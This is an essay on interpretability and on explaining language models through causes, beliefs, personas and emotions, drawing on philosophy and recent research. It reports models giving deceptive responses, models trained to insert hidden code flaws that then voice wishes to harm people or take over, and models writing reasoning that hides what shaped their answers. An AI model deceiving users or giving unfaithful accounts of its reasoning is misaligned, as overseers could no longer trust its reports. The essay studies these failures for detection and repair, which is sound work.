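Monitoring requires the least causal understanding. A smoke alarm works as long as smoke accompanies fire, and a probe can work in the same way even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested deception probes on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. A probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses in their tests, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses.

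Whether those rates are good enough depends on how common deception is. Suppose a model gives a million responses and 100 of them are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% will find 95 of these and also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. This may be acceptable if a slower check follows each alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not think their probes were good enough for a robust defence.

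The error rates may also change when the model or its users change. As Joshi and colleagues argue, predicting when a finding will carry over to new cases requires causal evidence. Newer tools for monitoring reasoning that a model does not write out make some use of causes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a "lens" that reads out concepts from a model's middle layers using derivatives, which measure how small changes in one layer affect later ones. The original lens averaged these derivatives over many positions in the text, including noisy ones. The new version sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate reading to each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. It is better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, but a monitor would also need a threshold and a known rate of false alarms.

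Repair requires knowledge of at least one cause that people can change. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each. It got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with a feature for refusal, which made the model pay less attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back up to 93%. (The aim was to test the explanation, not to make Claude more helpful to dangerous users.)

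But people can also repair a model with much less insight. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. The agents proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, checked its scores on safety benchmarks and tried again. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Nobody had to know which mechanism the training had altered. However, Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure. Without a good benchmark, an account of the mechanism may be the only way to tell whether training has removed a failure or only hidden it.

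Forecasting the effects of training requires more general causal knowledge, because the trained model doesn't exist yet. Runjin Chen and colleagues took a step towards this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They found directions in a model's activations for traits such as flattery, and measured how far a set of training examples lay along each direction compared with the model's own answers. This helped them predict, before training, which data would strengthen each trait.

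In a project supervised by Google DeepMind's team, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang used similar knowledge to steer training. Every example in the training data contained a misleading cue, so nothing in the data would train the model to ignore it. The researchers removed the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training, which prevented it from learning some bad habits. Such forecasts still cover only a few traits. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

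Assurance requires far more than the other uses because it concerns what a model will never do. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* notes that being certain of any answer about a model requires showing that no hidden structure in it could make the answer wrong. Sonnet 4.5's perfect score shows why good behaviour in tests isn't enough. Looking inside the model doesn't yet provide certainty either. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team, told Robert Wiblin in 2025 that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as seeing no realistic way to understand enough for "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want".

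It also matters who provides the assurance. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that a check on AI systems shouldn't rest entirely on the systems it is checking, so some people have to understand them. No single person has to understand everything, because a group can divide the work. But if each member assumes that someone else understands the hard part, there may be no one who does.

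People can't contest what they don't understand, and the same paper gives this as a reason to want understanding that has nothing to do with prediction or repair. A bank may be satisfied with a model that predicts defaults accurately, but a rejected applicant wants to know whether the decision depended on something it shouldn't have, which the model's accuracy doesn't show.

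## Can a model be understood through its beliefs, goals and reasons?

If a bank clerk had rejected the loan, the applicant would have asked for her reasons. Perhaps the clerk believed he would not repay and wanted to protect the bank's money. People often explain one another's actions this way without knowing anything about neurons. Many users explain chatbots the same way, saying that the chatbot thought they were joking or wanted to please them. It is unclear whether such explanations help anyone understand a learned model or only sound familiar.

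The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey wrote in 1894 that we explain nature but understand mental life. A geologist explains a landslide by finding its causes, whereas a historian understands why Caesar crossed the Rubicon by working out what he wanted and how he saw his situation.

The sociologist Max Weber thought that interpreting an action through its motive could not be separated from explaining what caused it. A man chopping wood might be earning a wage, stocking up for the winter or working off a fit of rage, and each motive would make sense of what he is doing. But an interpretation can make perfect sense and still be wrong, so Weber considered it only a plausible hypothesis until there was evidence that the motive had produced the action.

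### Having a reason and acting on it

By the 1950s, many English-speaking philosophers held that reasons are not causes. They thought that to give someone's reason is to redescribe the action so that it makes sense. Donald Davidson argued against this view in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). For Davidson, a reason combines a belief with a desire or some similar attitude. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants light and believes that the switch will provide it.

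Davidson's main argument was that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose the clerk knows that the applicant's income is low, and also dislikes people from his part of town. Either reason would make sense of her decision. If she acted on only one, something must distinguish it from the other. Davidson proposed that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her decision, and he challenged his opponents to give a better account of "because".

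One objection to treating reasons as causes was that a cause must be logically separate from its effect, whereas wanting to turn on a light seems tied by its meaning to turning on the light. Davidson answered that logical ties hold between descriptions, not between events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true because of its wording, but the spark still caused the fire. Another objection was that causes require laws, and no strict laws connect motives with actions. Davidson agreed that there are no strict laws in those terms, but thought there could be laws that cover the same events under other descriptions. For example, a hurricane reported in Tuesday's newspaper can cause a disaster reported in Wednesday's, although no law connects events described by when they were reported.

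Davidson himself later described a harder problem. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause him to let go, but they are not his reasons for letting go. So a reason has to cause an action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying exactly what that way is.

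Other philosophers, including George Wilson and Scott Sehon, think that a reason explains an action by identifying the goal the person was aiming at, and that this does not require a cause. They then have to say what makes it true that the clerk was aiming to protect the bank rather than to keep out people from one district. Most of us would try to find out by asking what she would have done with a well-paid applicant from the same street, which is Woodward's kind of what-if question.

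### Treating a system as rational

Daniel Dennett judged talk of beliefs by how well it predicts behaviour. One could try to predict a chess program's next move from the electrons in its chips or from its code, but it is far easier to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules and the position, then look for the best move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them.

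This can make beliefs sound like a convenient fiction. Dennett answered in "Real Patterns" (1991) that they are as real as any other pattern. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) restates his test, under which a pattern in some data is real if a finite description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts the data much better than chance.

Suppose a chatbot refuses about half of 1,000 requests. Recording each refusal or acceptance takes about 1,000 bits. An observer proposes that the chatbot wants to avoid helping people do harm, and this correctly predicts 950 of the responses. Listing the 50 exceptions takes about 280 bits, and stating the rule takes a few more. This description is much shorter than the full record, so by Dennett's test the pattern is real. If the rule also predicts how the chatbot will respond to new requests, the observer has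 learned something useful without looking inside the chatbot.

A different rule might miss a different 50 responses and be just as accurate. Dennett accepted that two people could ascribe different beliefs to the same system with equal success, and that there might be no deeper fact about who was right. This would be hard to accept in the case of Davidson's clerk. The applicant thinks there is a fact about whether she held his address against him, even if either motive predicts all her decisions so far.

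In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that raises the same difficulty in an extreme form. It contains a table of every sensible conversation of a certain length. When you type something, it looks up the conversation so far and prints the next line. Its behaviour could be the same as an intelligent person's, and we could predict both equally well from the intentional stance. If behaviour were all that mattered, the machine would have the same beliefs as the person, even though it only looks things up.

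Nobody could build Block's table. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, and even if only a tiny fraction make sense, the table would not fit in the universe. A defender of Dennett can therefore say that any real system that converses well must contain something more compact than a table. This is a good reply to Block's example, but it does not show that the system's contents resemble the beliefs we ascribe to it. An observer also cannot always tell whether an answer came from memory or from a general procedure.

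### Knowledge as a shared cause

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, looks for a kind of knowledge between merely conforming to a rule and storing facts explicitly. A program has explicit knowledge if, for example, its database contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and it retrieves that sentence when someone asks. At the other extreme, a network that tells cats from dogs conforms to the rule "pointy ears mean cat". If all its test pictures are typical, it conforms equally well to "slitted pupils mean cat". The fact that a network conforms to a rule therefore doesn't show how it works.

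Budding adopts an intermediate notion from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 defined tacit knowledge of a rule as a matter of causal structure. (This is the system's own knowledge, not an experienced user's feel for it, and Budding leaves open whether it is knowledge in any fuller sense.) Imagine a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". Davies set three conditions:

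- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs mean something. Here they are sentences and the names of cities.
- Causal systematicity: inputs that share a meaning pass through a shared mechanism. One mechanism handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, however someone words it, and another handles the Brandenburg Gate.
- Syntactic structure: those inputs have some property in common that sends them to the right mechanism.

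A network that had memorized each sentence separately might give the same answers. But changing one of its stored sentences would change only the answer that depends on it, whereas changing a shared mechanism would alter every answer about the Eiffel Tower. An intervention can therefore distinguish two systems that behave the same way, which the intentional stance could not do. Such interventions also answer an objection that W. V. Quine made to Noam Chomsky in 1970, that if speakers follow rules they cannot state, nobody can tell which of several sets of rules that fit their behaviour equally well guides them.

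Davies himself thought that neural networks would fail the third condition. The activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases need not share any exact property. Budding replies that a near match is enough. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and this similarity can cause the same mechanism to process them.

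Budding cites as evidence a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on the language model GPT-J. They gave it the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", then corrupted the activations for the tower's name until the model no longer predicted "Paris". Next they restored the original activations piece by piece and found that those in certain middle layers did the most to bring the answer back. The researchers then edited the weights of one such layer so that the model would answer "Rome". The change mostly carried over to rewordings of the sentence and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as we would expect if the edit had altered a shared mechanism.

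Budding calls this evidence preliminary. When Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, they found that edits in other layers succeeded about as well, so the tracing may not have shown where the model stores the fact. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a further weakness. After such an edit, the model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome could answer in both directions. The edited model seems to link the tower robustly to a city, which meets Davies's conditions for some questions about the tower, but it lacks much of what we expect of a belief.

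### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers wants interpretability researchers to look for whole thoughts and not just concepts. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a model, it might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the model's attitude to a proposition, because it matters a great deal whether the model represents a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about. Philosophers call such attitudes, including belief, desire and intention, propositional attitudes.

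He proposes a long-term project, thought logging, which would record a system's most important attitudes as it runs. The log for a chess program might contain the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and the resulting goal of making that move. An ideal log would also record which earlier attitudes led to which later ones, and which internal mechanisms were responsible. It would then meet Davidson's standard as well as Dennett's, because it would identify the reasons that caused the system to act.

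The project has a precedent in philosophy. In 1974 David Lewis imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to "solve for the rest": his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Davidson had set a similar problem the year before but let the interpreter use only behaviour. Researchers have more or less complete information about a neural network, which nobody has about a human being, and Chalmers thinks this gives them an advantage.

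They would still need principles for inferring attitudes from numbers. According to Chalmers, the usual principles are those behind probes and interventions, which concern what information a state carries and how the system uses it. Kenneth Li and colleagues combined the two methods in 2023 in a network trained on the board game Othello. Their probe could detect from the activations whether a given square held a black piece. When they altered the activations so that the probe's output changed to "white", the network chose moves that suited a white piece there.

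None of the methods that Chalmers reviews comes close to producing a log:

| Method | What it finds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing and editing facts | Where one chosen fact has its effect | Facts nobody thought to look for, and goals |
| Probes | Whether activations track a chosen proposition | Goals, and known answers for training the probe on realistic topics |
| Sparse autoencoders | A long list of active features | How concepts combine into propositions, and the attitude taken to them |
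| Written reasoning | Whole propositions, sometimes with goals and probabilities | Assurance that the text matches the process inside |

Some of the gaps are closing. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues built probes that detect names and countries separately, then check whether the model has bound a particular pair together. They can read off that Greg lives in Italy without a special probe for that sentence. But the method works in miniature worlds with a fixed set of relations, and it finds only the model's beliefs. Goals are the attitudes that matter most for safety, and researchers usually have no independent record of a model's goals with which to train a probe.

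Chalmers avoids the objection that models have no minds, and so no beliefs, by defining attitudes broadly enough that even a thermostat has them. It represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Whether a system also has beliefs in the full mental sense is a separate question. Another objection is that everything a model does can already be predicted from its weights, so we don't need to talk about its goals. Chalmers replies that people can't follow such a prediction, that it gives no reason for the action, and that it misses generalizations. A chess program might protect its king in a thousand positions through a thousand different calculations, and "it wants to avoid checkmate" covers them all. He does not claim that such explanations are always the best, and calculations from the weights will often predict more accurately.

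### Explaining a model by its character

Users usually form an idea of what a chatbot is like and expect it to act in character, rather than ascribing beliefs to it one at a time. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, defend a version of this practice. A language model first learns to predict text, which requires it to simulate the people in the text. For example, to continue a story about a man who gives his friend a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself, the model has to keep track of the man's motives. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes in conversations with users. On this view, people can explain much of what a chatbot does by the Assistant's traits, beliefs and goals.

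This account explains some odd results. When researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code without telling the user, the models also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, although nothing in the code concerned world domination. A person who secretly sabotages a customer's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so each example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. The account also implies that the effect should disappear if the user asks for insecure code, because the Assistant is then only doing what was asked. When researchers tested this, the broad change in behaviour did not occur. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

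Marks and colleagues ascribe goals to the Assistant character, not to the network, and they say that the network's model of the Assistant predicts behaviour. In the same way, a fictional character's jealousy explains why he lies, but the author's idea of the character causes the words on the page. Meeting Davidson's demand requires finding the model of the Assistant inside the network and showing that it affects behaviour.

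In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues examined versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. They found a feature that was more active in these versions and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Raising the feature's activity increased the bad behaviour, and lowering it suppressed the behaviour. So the description "it is acting like a villain" corresponded to something researchers could change, with the result one would expect.

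The account is harder to test where models do not behave like people. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it was true, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a coherent Assistant and failing, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but if humanlike behaviour supports the account and strange behaviour is treated only as a bad portrayal, very little could count against it. A test that distinguishes a bad portrayal from no portrayal would help, such as checking whether the features for the Assistant's character are still active and still affect the output.

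They are also unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme, the network could be only a simulator, with all the goals belonging to the characters it simulates. At the other, it could have alien goals of its own and use the Assistant as a mask. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for instance to keep users engaged, even though no character has that aim.

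In one experiment, Marks and colleagues wrote a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. On heads, the Assistant would calculate a probability with dice, and on tails, it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the same model before its later training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The later training had evidently produced a preference that also affected what the model wrote for the user. This might be the Assistant's preference influencing the user's text, or a sign of something beyond the character. Marks and colleagues do not think their evidence decides the matter.

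### What follows from calling it desperation?

Chatbots also write as if they had emotions. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to get worse at the same time. But a hopeless position in the game could cause both. To find out whether anything like panic affects the reasoning, researchers have to change the panic-like state while keeping the game position the same.

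In April 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), they found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, such as curiosity, frustration and desperation. These tracked the emotional tone of the conversation and causally influenced what the model wrote. The researchers called the result "functional emotions", and did not claim that Claude feels anything. (Chalmers observes that to identify conscious states, one may also need a scientific theory of how physical or computational processes give rise to consciousness.)

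If changing the representation of desperation changes what Claude writes, then the output depends partly on that representation, as Davidson and Woodward would require. But readers also associate the word "desperation" with much that they know about desperate people, and the experiment does not confirm that all of it applies to Claude. In animals and people, emotions reorganize attention, the speed of decisions and motivation. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* finds that Claude's representations alter its output without this kind of reorganization, so someone who expected a "desperate" model to rush its decisions might be wrong. The representations are also consistent and distinct from one another, whereas the same human emotion can involve quite different patterns of brain activity.

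A psychological label can still be useful for predicting a model's behavior and repairing it. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a commentary from a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, suggests that the experiments could lead to a kind of psychiatric monitoring and treatment for language models. Such a label may be the shortest available description of what many parts of a model do at once. Trust in it should depend on how many of its usual implications someone has checked.

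### Asking the model for its reasons

The obvious way to learn someone's reasons is to ask, and Anthropic researchers did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku after tracing how it adds 36 and 59. One route in the model estimated that the sum was near 92. A parallel route used a memorized table for final digits, in which 6 and 9 give a 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

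This method is correct and justifies the answer, 95, but it doesn't explain how Claude reached it. According to the researchers, Claude learned to describe addition from text in which people describe it, while training separately shaped how it adds, so nothing forced its description to match what it does.

In this case Claude had to answer in one word and gave its account afterwards. When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning can be one of the causes of the answer, because the model reads its own text as it continues. But the reasoning may still leave out something that influenced the answer. The same researchers asked Claude for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. Claude cannot work out this cosine unaided. It worked backwards from 4, wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and presented this as an ordinary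 step. When they suggested a different final answer, the steps changed to fit it. On a problem that required the square root of 64, which Claude can calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever they suggested.

People do this too. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right and said they chose it for its quality. None of them mentioned its position. Quality is a sensible reason for choosing stockings, but it couldn't explain their choice because the pairs were identical.

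*Lie to Me* (2026) measures how often this happens in 12 models that write out their reasoning. The test puts a hint in the question and looks at cases where the hint influenced the answer. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 such cases, or 69.7%. Models varied widely:

| Model | Influenced answers that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |
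| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |

Another language model judged whether each text acknowledged the hint, and the figures depend on the judging method. A second procedure gave 97.6% for the first model in the table and 71.9% for the second. The rates also don't apply directly to other influences. A model can easily mention a hint because it is visible text, but a bias that training has spread over millions of weights may leave no text to quote. A model that mentions a hint also hasn't necessarily described what effect the hint had.

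A bank could have a language model generate reasons for every rejected application, and many of those reasons would be good ones for rejecting someone. To learn whether an applicant's address counted against him, the bank would have to change the address, along with details that might reveal it, such as his school, and run the application again.
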